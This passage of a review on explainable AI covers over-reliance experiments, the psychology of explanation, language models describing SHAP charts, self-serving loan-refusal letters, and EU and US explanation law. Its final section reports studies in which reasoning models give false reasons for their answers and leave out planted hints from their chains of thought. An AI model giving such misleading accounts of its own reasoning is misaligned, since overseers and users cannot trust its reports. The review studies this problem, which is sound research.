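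The difference between the two jobs probably comes from how easily people could check the highlighted area. Factory workers could compare the marked spot with a picture of a faultless board and often see at a glance whether a component was missing. A heat map on an X-ray shows a radiologist where to look, but it doesn't make it easier to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion. The factory heat map could be useful even if it didn't accurately explain the AI's score, because workers could see when nothing was wrong at the marked spot. A bad map might still draw their attention away from a real defect elsewhere.

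### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues directly tested how checking affects over-reliance. They argue that over-reliance is often a choice, because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people won't check. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

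In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people, it also highlighted its route through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall, so people could spot the error just by following the route.

The highlighted route made no notable difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help on the medium mazes too, so the task apparently had to be harder than they thought for the explanation to reduce over-reliance. They also gave some people the route in words ("left, up, right"), which takes much longer to trace, and found that over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow. It also fell when they paid people more for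 correct answers, which supports the idea that over-reliance is partly a choice.

The mazes show what a good explanation can do, because every wrong answer came with a flaw that anyone could recognise. Few real explanations are like this. A SHAP chart for a wrongly refused loan applicant looks much like one for a rightly refused applicant. Even if the chart describes the model perfectly, a loan officer can't use it to check whether the applicant would have repaid. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that for most tasks no explanation method makes this easy.

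### How much an explanation can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to work out how much an explanation could help before anyone tests it on people. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how every piece of information relates to the truth. If V is the information available, this decision-maker's average score is

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

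where s is the true state (whether the applicant would repay), a is the action (approve or refuse), and u is the score for taking that action in that state. The formula has the decision-maker choose the best action for each possible v, then averages the results.

An explanation would never improve this ideal score, because a program computes the explanation from the application and the model's prediction, and an ideal decision-maker who has both already has all the information in it. Explanations can help real people only because real people miss some of the useful information, so we need to know how much they miss.

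Guo and colleagues break this down into three quantities. Suppose 70 of every 100 loan applicants repay. An officer who approves everyone is right 70% of the time, and an ideal reader of the applications would be right 85% of the time. The *theoretic value* is the difference, 15 percentage points. The *human-complementary value* is the part still to gain beyond the information the officers already use. If an ideal decision-maker who saw only the officers' own decisions, made without explanations, could reach 83%, the officers have already used most of the information, and this value is only 2 points. If that decision-maker could reach only 74%, it is 11 points. The *behavioural value* is the change in people's actual scores when they get the explanation, as measured in an experiment.

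They applied this to the fake hotel reviews from Lai and Tan's experiment and to Bansal and colleagues' beer and book reviews. The table gives some of the behavioural values, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted by LIME | +10 (7 to 13) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
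| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted at random | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Beer reviews | Words supporting the AI's answer | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Book reviews | Words supporting the AI's answer | +1 (0 to 2) |

People are bad at spotting fake reviews. Without explanations, their decisions achieved at most about a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing from the base rate, so they had plenty of room to do better. By contrast, almost anyone can tell whether a beer review is positive. The highlighted words in those reviews were informative, but people already got nearly all of that information from reading the text. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the disappointing result before the experiment, and that researchers could save effort by first testing a few people without explanations.

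The random highlights complicate this account because they were in effect placebo explanations, yet they produced about two-thirds of the gain from real ones. This is probably because any highlighting made people trust the AI more, and the AI was right far more often than they were. If so, only about 3 of the 10 points came from the information in LIME's highlights, and the confidence intervals overlap enough that even this is uncertain. The behavioural value counts greater deference to a good AI as a benefit, which is correct as a measure of accuracy but gives little evidence of whether people used the reasons.

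Guo and colleagues also argue that an explanation can help people who can't use it to verify the answer, as long as it tends to look different when the AI is wrong. For instance, a loan officer might learn that the model's refusals are often mistaken when the explanation puts most of the weight on length of residence. She couldn't verify any single refusal, but she would know which ones to examine. But to learn this, she would have to find out how such cases turned out, which lenders rarely do. A default may come years after the loan, and nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

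### Which conditions favour a benefit

The best-supported finding is that explanations help when they make the AI's answer easy to check, as they did in the maze experiments and the factory. Explanations also help more when the task is hard, but only if checking stays easy. The law school questions were hard, and explanations didn't raise accuracy on them, probably because finding the flaw in an argument for a wrong answer takes about as much thought as answering the question.

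The evidence that explanations help experts more than lay users is weaker. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers with no experience of it, and heat maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, not much less than the 7.7 points for the factory's own staff. The radiologists had an average of 13.5 years' experience and still accepted about half of the AI's mistakes when they had heat maps. Expertise should matter most when only an expert can check what the explanation points to, as when a mushroom picker knows that the model has overlooked the species.

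Lending meets these conditions only in part. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each decided on eight loan applications with no AI, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and one of four kinds of explanation. Feature attributions didn't improve accuracy, but counterfactuals did, mainly by making people more willing to follow the AI when it was right. People still found counterfactuals harder to understand.

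A loan officer can check only part of an explanation. If it cites a large debt, she can quickly compare the figure with the applicant's records and catch a mistake she couldn't have seen from the score alone. But she has no similar way to check whether the debt, if recorded correctly, is a good reason to refuse this applicant.

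## What makes an explanation useful to a person without AI training?

In 2017, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg accused XAI researchers of designing explanations for themselves and advised them to learn from psychology and philosophy. Miller then surveyed more than 250 publications from those fields. The survey focuses on how people explain everyday events to each other, such as why someone opened a door, so applying its findings to a loan model is an extrapolation.

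### Why this rather than that?

People usually want to know why an event happened instead of something else they had in mind, which philosophers call the *foil*. They rarely want to know everything that led to the event. In one of Miller's examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it closed. It doesn't help if they wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would be an equally good reason to do that.

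Contrastive questions can also be easier to answer. If a program labels a picture as a spider and the user asks why it isn't a beetle, the explanation only needs to mention that the animal has eight legs, not six, and can leave out the eyes and wings. By mentioning the beetle, the user also shows which part of the program's reasoning they don't follow.

An explanation method must identify the foil, the alternative the person has in mind, but people often leave it unsaid. An applicant who asks "why?" may mean why the lender refused instead of approving, why it refused them and not a friend on the same salary, or why it refused this year after approving last year. When the foil is unstated, Miller suggests using the normal case, so a patient who tests positive for glaucoma would hear how they differ from typical people without it.

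Shapley values already involve a choice of this kind, because the analyst picks the reference case and so in effect decides which question the applicant asked. The refused applicant's values are −15 for income and −25 for debt when compared with a typical applicant, but 0 and −30 when compared with someone who only just passed.

Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber argue that people sometimes ask out of curiosity how a fact came about, and that a good answer then has to trace the whole chain of causes. A contrastive answer wouldn't satisfy a journalist who wanted to know how the lender's scoring works.

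### Choosing a few causes

An event can have many causes even after the foil has narrowed them down, but people usually mention one or two. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, oxygen in the air was certainly a cause, while faulty seals were only a likely one. The seals still seem the better explanation, because every shuttle launches into oxygen but most have sound seals.

People also favour causes that someone could have controlled. In one experiment, participants read about a man who came home late and found his wife unconscious. She later died. He had stopped at a bar on the way, and three events he couldn't control, such as unusual traffic, had also delayed him. When participants imagined how things might have gone differently, they overwhelmingly changed his decision to stop at the bar.

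The choice of cause depends on point of view too. Kahneman and Tversky told people about a fatal crash between Mr Jones and a teenage driver. People who took the perspective of Mr Jones's family tended to imagine him acting differently, such as not taking an unusual route home, while those who took the perspective of the teenager's family more often imagined the teenager acting differently. A lender's engineer and a refused loan applicant might likewise pick different causes from the same list.

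An explanation method could imitate these habits by leaving out the features on which an applicant is ordinary and starting with those they can change. A shorter list may also give the important reasons more weight. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Irrelevant facts about him made the predictions less extreme in both cases, apparently because people assumed the facts mattered. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when the experimenters said they had picked the facts at random. A chart of twenty SHAP values might also make a decisive debt seem less important.

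However, short explanations can leave people with a weaker understanding of the system. Kulesza and colleagues varied the correctness and completeness of a song recommender's explanations. People understood the system best when the explanations were both correct and complete, and completeness helped more than correctness. They liked correct but incomplete explanations least, and asked for more clarification when given them. A selective explanation may therefore suit someone who wants to understand one refusal, but not someone who wants to learn how the model works.

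### Simple explanations and likely ones

Read and Marcus-Newhall told people about Cheryl, who had gained weight and was tired and nauseous. One explanation was that she was pregnant. Another was that she had stopped exercising and had both mononucleosis and a stomach virus. People preferred the pregnancy explanation, which may have been sensible, since one event is often more likely than three together.

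Lombrozo separated simplicity from probability by telling people how common each disease was and making a combination of several diseases more likely than a single disease. Miller reports that this weakened people's preference for the single disease, but they still chose the combination only when it was much more likely. The preference weakened again when Lombrozo stated the combination's probability directly, so it may arise partly because people find it hard to combine probabilities.

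An applicant may therefore be satisfied with one reason even when the refusal had two. Of the 40 points that separate the refused applicant from a typical one, 10 arise only because low income and high debt occur together, but the applicant would find it easier to accept a letter that gave debt as the only reason.

Statistics on their own also make poor explanations. A student who asks why they got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most of the class got about 50%. "People with debts like yours default more often" has the same weakness, but a model that has learned only correlations provides no cause to cite. A designer who wants a more satisfying letter may be tempted to add a cause that isn't in the model.

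Miller suggests that a less likely explanation may sometimes be better if it is more convincing and the aim is to build trust or get someone to act in a positive way. This seems a bad rule for a lender, because it would justify citing "employment stability" to an applicant whose job the model never considered. It would be safer to use simplicity to decide which of the true reasons to give first.

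### Explanation as conversation

The psychologist Denis Hilton describes explaining as a conversation in which one person closes a gap in another's knowledge. It follows the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for any cooperative conversation, which are that speakers should say what they believe to be true, say as much as necessary and no more, stay relevant, and be clear. In one experiment, people read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and then explained his behaviour to a partner. They talked about the circumstances of the fight if the partner already knew about George's character, and about his character if the partner already knew the circumstances.

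A system that explains this way has to keep track of what the user already knows and accept follow-up questions. The philosopher Douglas Walton adds that the explainer should finish by asking new questions to check that the other person has understood. Few refusal letters could do this, but a website could ask applicants what they think would have changed the decision and correct them if they are wrong.

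TalkToModel, a system by Slack and colleagues, lets people type questions about a model and get answers in ordinary language. A language model translates each question into a form that explanation methods can process. According to *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, conversational systems of this kind have improved people's performance on objective tasks, but they assume that users know which questions to ask. This is a serious limitation because people who misread a SHAP chart often don't realise they have anything to ask. In *MetaExplainer*, Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025) add that TalkToModel's reliance on rules restricts the types of question it can answer.

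### Rewriting the refusal

A SHAP chart of the refusal would show points lost to both income and debt. The most likely foil is approval, and of the two factors, only a change in debt could have led to approval by itself. A contrastive and selective letter might therefore read: "We refused your application because your debt is high. With your present income and a typical debt, you would have scored 60, and we approve applicants at 55."

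If the score varies smoothly with debt, the letter could add that paying off five-sixths of the excess would have been enough. The lender has to check first that the applicant can do this. If the applicant can't pay the debt off early, the lender should admit that no available change would have led to approval. It should not advise the applicant to earn more, because they would still be refused.

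The new letter is easier to act on than the chart, but it no longer mentions income. Suppose a clerk mistakenly recorded the applicant's typical income as low. Correcting the mistake would raise the score to 50, and the applicant would then have to pay off only a quarter of the excess debt instead of five-sixths. An applicant told only about the debt would have no reason to check the income figure. The letter also leaves out that a low income lowers the score more when debt is high. The lender could add that income counted against the applicant too, and give the full figures to anyone who asks.

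Psychology supports this design only indirectly. The story of Mr Bianchi is about which causes people pick when they look back on an event. It doesn't show whether refused applicants who read about an achievable change then make it, or whether those who do get a loan.

### Evidence for the user's own ideas

A letter explaining a loan refusal justifies a decision the lender has already made. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects to using this kind of explanation when the reader has to make the decision. He compares two imaginary friends. Bluster tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

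Most explanation methods justify a recommendation the system has already made. Even a contrastive explanation usually gives only the evidence for the recommended option and against the others. Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, which gives evidence for and against each option and needn't recommend any of them. For example, a doctor examining a skin lesion might have seven possible diagnoses. The system would narrow these to three, and the doctor could ask about any of them. For basal cell carcinoma, it might list the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its itchiness and asymmetric shape as evidence against.

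Miller's argument rests partly on a study of trainee anaesthetists, in which the best trainees formed an early hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Miller intends the approach for important decisions that a responsible person has time to consider, and accepts that it will probably take more mental effort. People who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence. The show of hands for Prudence is weak support too, because participants in earlier experiments least liked the designs that made them think for themselves, even when those designs reduced over-reliance.

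Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal on 302 lay people, who judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The system measured the evidence that a feature x provides for a price range h by its *weight of evidence*:

$$\text{woe}(h\mid x)=\log\frac{P(x\mid h)}{P(x\mid \text{not } h)}$$

If half of the expensive houses are new but only a quarter of the others are, being new has a weight of log 2, or about 0.69, in favour of a high price. A negative weight counts against a high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about the predicted price. Another saw the same evidence with the prediction hidden, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no prediction.

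| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The group with evidence on all prices made slightly better decisions than the others and took no longer. But the AI was wrong about half of the houses, which favours any design that makes people agree with it less. If the percentages stayed the same with a better AI, the advantage over showing a prediction would disappear once the AI was right about 76% of the time, even if people who rejected a wrong prediction always found the right price.

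Evidence can mislead people as much as a recommendation can. One house was expensive, but the evidence favoured a medium price, and everyone who saw the evidence on all prices chose medium.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no such gain in accuracy. They asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who got recommendations, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, and people with no AI. Those who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation.

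Recommendations did lower the amount of evidence people needed before they accepted a theme. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias because it changes which mistakes people make without changing how many. They warn that it could lead to false accusations in a criminal investigation. But people without AI were cautious, and a lower threshold could be an improvement where missing something is worse than a false alarm, as in disease screening.

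An applicant could also use such a system to plan. If they asked about earning more, the system could reply that a typical income wouldn't be enough by itself. They could then ask about also paying off some of the debt. Nobody in these studies used a system for this purpose.

### Putting charts into words

Many developers now use a language model to describe the output of an explanation method such as SHAP. The language model is then describing another system's results rather than explaining its own answers. This adds a second possible source of error, since SHAP may misrepresent the model it is applied to, and the language model may then describe SHAP's output incorrectly.

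Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) ran into the second problem in *ContextualSHAP*. Their software sends SHAP values and charts to ChatGPT and asks for a description suited to a general or expert reader. ChatGPT sometimes confused the model's average prediction with its prediction for a specific person. In a medical setting, a patient could mistake the average risk for their own. Dwiyanti and colleagues added definitions of both terms to the instructions, but their evaluation measured only how understandable people found the text.

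MetaExplainer goes further and starts from the user's question, such as why a 60-year-old woman with a certain body mass index is more likely to have diabetes. One language model identifies the type of explanation needed and the features mentioned, the program runs a suitable method such as SHAP, and another language model writes up the results. Chari and colleagues report that the text scored only 25% on an automated measure of faithfulness to those results. Yet more than 90% of the 20 participants, all of whom worked with AI, responded positively when asked whether the system helped them build trust. The automated measure may understate the text's faithfulness, but the participants' trust is not evidence that the text was accurate.

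The main experiment on lay readers so far is *Can AI Help Explain AI?*. In it, 128 people recruited online in August 2026 saw charts from seven scenarios, including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart both with and without a description by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and rated two statements from 1 to 5:

| Average rating | Chart only | Chart and text | Difference |
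|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 | +0.35 |
| Trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.26 |

Both ratings rose in all seven scenarios, and an earlier study of 63 people, which used an older language model, had similar results. The gains were larger for people who seldom used explanation tools, which is encouraging for lay users. But 59.4% of the participants said they used such tools at least weekly, so they were not typical of refused applicants. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention checks, though their results were similar to those of the full group.

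The experiment did not test participants' understanding. They never had to predict an output, find an error or answer a question about a chart, so the ratings cannot show whether the text taught them something or only made them feel informed. The researchers acknowledge that the text may have created an illusion of understanding. The experiment also had no placebo text, and because every participant saw both versions, many could probably guess which one was supposed to be better.

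People may not have read the text closely. The description of the circuit board chart runs to more than 150 words, but adding text lengthened page visits by only about 5%, a difference that could be due to chance. People may have skimmed the text, or read it instead of studying the chart.

Some of the text also gave people reasons to trust the system that were unrelated to the prediction. The researchers had instructed the language model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The circuit board text therefore cited the gain in accuracy from the factory experiment by Senoner and colleagues, which could increase a reader's trust without explaining the board in the picture. The same text also included a useful warning that the heat map shows where the model found something unusual but not why.

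Fluent text can also draw people away from better information. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers decided whether to rely on an AI's verdicts about factual claims. All of them could click to open the documents behind each verdict. Some also got a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty, while a control group got text that only restated the verdict and the AI's certainty. Participants overwhelmingly rated the documents as the most useful source, but used them less often when they had an explanation. They went back to the documents when an explanation seemed flawed, but this protects people only from errors they can notice.

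An applicant might not notice an inaccurate description of the loan model, because they have no access to the model and can't check what the description claims. Given the SHAP values, a language model could easily write, "Raising your income to a typical level would add 15 points to your score." The sentence is clear and matches the number on the chart, but the true gain is 20 points. The lender can catch the mistake by running the model again with a typical income, and could check every such claim this way before sending the letter.

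## What if the explainer has an interest in how the system looks?

A lender can check every claim in a refusal letter by rerunning its model, but it also decides which true claims to include. The organisation that built or bought the model usually chooses the explanation method, its settings and the wording of the letter, and it has to answer any complaint that follows. Unlike engineers who misjudge their own explanations in good faith, a lender may see what an explanation reveals and prefer to send a different one.

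Suppose the lender suspects that its model's treatment of low incomes is unfair to women, more of whom work part-time, and would rather not mention income in its letters. Shapley values count income against the refused applicant when the comparison is with a typical applicant, but not when it is with someone who only just passed. The shortest counterfactual also leaves out income and mentions only the debt. All three explanations are correct, so the lender can use either of the last two without lying. The counterfactual is also the most useful explanation for the applicant, so nobody could tell from the letter whether the lender chose it to help the applicant or to protect itself.

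### When the two sides want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that post hoc explanations can't serve their legal purpose in *adversarial* contexts, where the parties' interests conflict, as opposed to *cooperative* ones, where everyone has the same goal. A company that sells a tool for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to get the most helpful explanations possible. But a bank that refuses a loan has an incentive to give an explanation that is hard to challenge, because the customer may use it to contest the refusal.

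Lawmakers want explanations to build trust and to help people contest a decision or do better next time. A false explanation doesn't help people contest or improve, and it builds trust only until someone exposes it. Between people, an explainer who expects further questions has a reason to be truthful, but a bank may send a refused applicant one letter and never deal with them again. Even an honest bank has to choose which explanation to give, because a complicated model has many correct descriptions of how its output depends on its input, and no single true reason for a decision. This is also why explanation methods disagree. An applicant who would have preferred a different description can't show that it is more correct than the bank's.

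Bordt and colleagues used public datasets to show how much choice the bank has. On German credit records with 20 features, a common type of black-box model had more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. The explanation also depends on which model the bank chooses. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. On breast cancer data, one model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while another with a similar error rate had none. In an artificial example with two groups, switching SHAP's comparison from the applicant's own group to the whole population moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other.

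An outside examiner can check the bank's explanations only if she can run the model, and Bordt and colleagues point out that she then no longer needs the explanations. She can choose her own test cases and measure directly whether the model treats men and women differently. If she also gets the source code and training data, she can check that the bank applied its explanation method properly, but she can't say which of several reasonable methods it should have used.

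Rudin objected to explaining black boxes because the explanations must sometimes be wrong. The argument about conflicting interests is in one way more worrying, because it applies even if every explanation is right. It leads to a similar recommendation, that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions if the law demands real explanations of them. Bordt and colleagues expected such models to leave less room for manipulation, but knew of no research testing this where interests conflict.

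The argument is strongest against letting the bank choose the explanation, and weaker against explanations in general, because a regulator could choose instead. The regulator could, for example, require every lender to report the smallest change in each feature that would have led to approval, or to say that no such change exists. That rule would be somewhat arbitrary, and the lender would still choose the model, but it could no longer pick from 100 counterfactuals.

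The division into two contexts is also too simple for lending. If the bank rejects a good customer because a clerk entered the wrong debt figure, both sides gain from finding the mistake. Their interests conflict most when the explanation might reveal discrimination or a poor model.

### Seven faults

Martens and colleagues list seven faults that an explanation can have, each with an example from credit scoring:

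| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Unfaithful | The letter cites employment stability, which the model doesn't use |
| Irrelevant | The letter cites every available feature, though most had no effect on the decision |
| Unstable | An approximate SHAP calculation, run twice on the same case, gives two different sets of important features |
| Incoherent | A person without technical training gets a SHAP explanation as the reason for a refusal |
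| Revealing | "If your income were higher than $3,000, you would have been approved" gives away the bank's secret threshold |
| Unnecessary | The letter lists the top 100 features, when $200 more income would have been enough |
| Cherry-picked | The letter asks for a higher income, ten more years in the job and a loan $100,000 smaller, and leaves out that a man would have got the loan |

Several of these problems are more likely to come from carelessness than from self-interest. A bank gains little by sending unstable explanations, although one with two lists of important features can send the one it prefers. Long or technical explanations are more convenient for a bank, since a customer who can't find the decisive reason among 100 features is unlikely to argue.

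"Revealing" is a fault mainly from the bank's point of view. A refused applicant can use an explanation like the sentence about $3,000, which also fixes the problem with the list of 100 features. A bank that uses the list of faults as a guide to good explanations would therefore have to decide whether "good" means good for the bank or good for the applicant.

The cherry-picked letter is the hardest to detect because everything in it is true. The three changes would have led to approval. Martens and colleagues give a similar example from outside lending, in which a carmaker blames its self-driving car's crash on bad road conditions or human error and doesn't mention that the car braked late. They made up these examples, and neither they nor Bordt and colleagues report how often real companies select explanations this way.

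### A phone contract for ten euros

In at least one real case under European law, the explanation didn't match the decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

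CK relied on Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. If such a decision concerns a contract, Article 22 adds the right to have a person step in and to contest the outcome. Lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, and in 2022 Bordt and colleagues still thought it gave no general one.

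In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people who face these automated decisions have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied". Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people couldn't follow either. The complexity of a model doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

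This comes close to recommending counterfactuals. One person can have more than 100 of them, so a company could follow the suggestion and still choose the one that suits it. The words "actually applied" rule out invented reasons, but they don't specify which true reasons the company must give.

The ruling also left CK with few ways to check what the company told her. An expert appointed by a Vienna court had thought she should get the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule. She could have used these to test the explanation, but the Court of Justice didn't require the company to hand them over. The demand for plain language is partly responsible, because an explanation simple enough for CK to understand is unlikely to contain enough detail for her to verify it.

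Officials are responsible for verifying explanations. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its trade secrets limited what it had to disclose. The judges decided that a company making this argument must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. They also ruled out laws like Austria's, which excluded trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule. Data protection authorities can also demand any information they need for an investigation. These checks happen after someone complains, and the ruling doesn't require anyone to check an explanation before a company sends it.

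### The AI Act and its dates

The GDPR provisions cover decisions made by software alone, so they may not apply when a loan officer considers a model's score and then makes a real decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover such cases as well. According to the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that control access to essential services such as credit. The decision must also have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where no other EU law already provides this right.

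Its starting date is somewhat unclear. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, when most of the Act began to apply. Shortly before then, the EU amended the Act. The official text (Council of the European Union, 2026) postpones three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers, but it doesn't postpone Article 86 itself, which is in Chapter IX. Read literally, the amended Act has provided the right since August 2026.

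Article 86 probably has little practical force yet. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, explains that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that it doesn't have a high-risk system until those rules apply. It could also cite the amended Article 111, under which the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly from that date onwards, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender that keeps its present model unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The courts haven't settled these points, and the GDPR's right to an explanation doesn't depend on them.

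Article 86 doesn't provide for anyone to verify explanations either. A person who suspects a breach can complain to a national market surveillance authority, but in July 2026 FPF reported that several countries had not yet appointed authorities to supervise certain AI systems.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The US duty is narrower but more specific. Under the CFPB comment, a lender that relies on a scoring system can't cite "employment stability" if the system didn't use it.

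The duty still lets the lender choose which group to compare the applicant with, and the lender may be able to use that choice to keep income off the list. As in Europe, the lender writes the explanation itself, and a regulator or court normally examines it only afterwards.

### Something to contest

A supporter of these laws can reply that even a self-interested explanation is better than none, because it gives the applicant something to contest. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without an explanation, people can't spot mistakes or discrimination, or decide whether a complaint is worthwhile. It proposes that people first ask for an explanation, then complain to the authority if the explanation suggests that the company broke the rules. BEUC campaigned for Article 86 but warns that without clear guidance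 the right could become "a purely formal obligation".

CK's case supports the reply up to a point. The information she received was bad, but it was useful because it contradicted the outcome. It described a woman with very good credit, yet the assessment had lost her a €10 phone contract, which gave the Vienna court grounds to doubt the company. But CK was still trying to get a proper explanation more than five years after an Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, and few people would persist that long over a phone contract.

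An explanation also commits the lender to a claim that applicants can later test. A letter might say that the lender would have approved the application if the applicant's debt had been typical. If the applicant then pays off the excess and the lender refuses again, although nothing else has changed, the applicant has good evidence that the letter was wrong or that the lender has changed its model. Applicants can also correct a wrong debt figure as soon as they see it in the letter.

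This works much less well for problems the letter leaves out, such as a wrongly recorded income. The woman told she needs a higher income and a smaller loan can't tell that a man with her finances would have been approved. She might even be less likely to complain than with no explanation, because the letter makes the refusal seem justified. Bordt and colleagues consider this false reassurance the worst outcome, though neither they nor BEUC measured how explanations affect the number of complaints.

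To find that kind of discrimination, someone has to compare decisions across many people, or change "female" to "male" and run the model again. Refused applicants could pool their letters, but each letter would still contain only what the lender chose to include. Martens and colleagues favour requiring developers to tell regulators in advance what harm their explanations could do, because the people who receive explanations currently have to judge the quality for themselves. A regulator would learn more if it were allowed to run the model, because it could then look for discrimination without waiting for an applicant to suspect it.

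## Can a language model explain its own behaviour?

When someone asks a chatbot "Why did you say that?", it replies within seconds in ordinary words. For people without AI training, this is now probably the most common explanation of an AI system's output, much more familiar than a SHAP chart. Researchers call it a *self-explanation* because the same model produces both the answer and the explanation, without a separate explanation method.

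MYCIN also explained itself, by printing the rule it was running, but a language model has no such rule to print. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process went. The explanation may still be right, but nothing in the way the model produces it guarantees that.

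### Reasoning before the answer, reasons after it

A language model can write its reasons before or after it answers. In a *chain of thought*, it writes out its reasoning first, so the answer can depend on it. Developers train *reasoning models* to do this at length, often in a passage separate from the reply. A *post hoc self-explanation* comes after the answer. A chatbot's reply to "why?" is post hoc, even if the model also reasoned before answering.

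Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The 50 questions they chose each had one item that appeared over 99% of the time, in this example Einstein. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning, telling it to leave that item out. Some sentences gave an absurd reason (Einstein was human, and the model hated humans) and others a mild one (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

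| Model | Item still listed, absurd reason | Item still listed, mild reason | Absurd reason given when asked | Mild reason given when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted sentence usually removed the item, so written reasoning can change an answer. Most of the explanations given afterwards cited a different reason, such as a wish to cover a range of fields. Hao and colleagues seem to have asked their question about every list, including those that still named Einstein, which makes the figures in the last two columns too low. For DeepSeek-R1 and the mild reasons, the true figure could be as high as 63%. Correcting for this hardly changes the figures for the absurd reasons.

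### Hints that go unmentioned

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still leave out other influences on that answer. To test for this, researchers plant a hint in the question, find the cases where it changes the answer, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in 2023. In one, the correct answer to every sample question in the prompt was listed first. Models then tended to choose the first option for the next question, and their chains of thought didn't mention the pattern.

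In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more complete.

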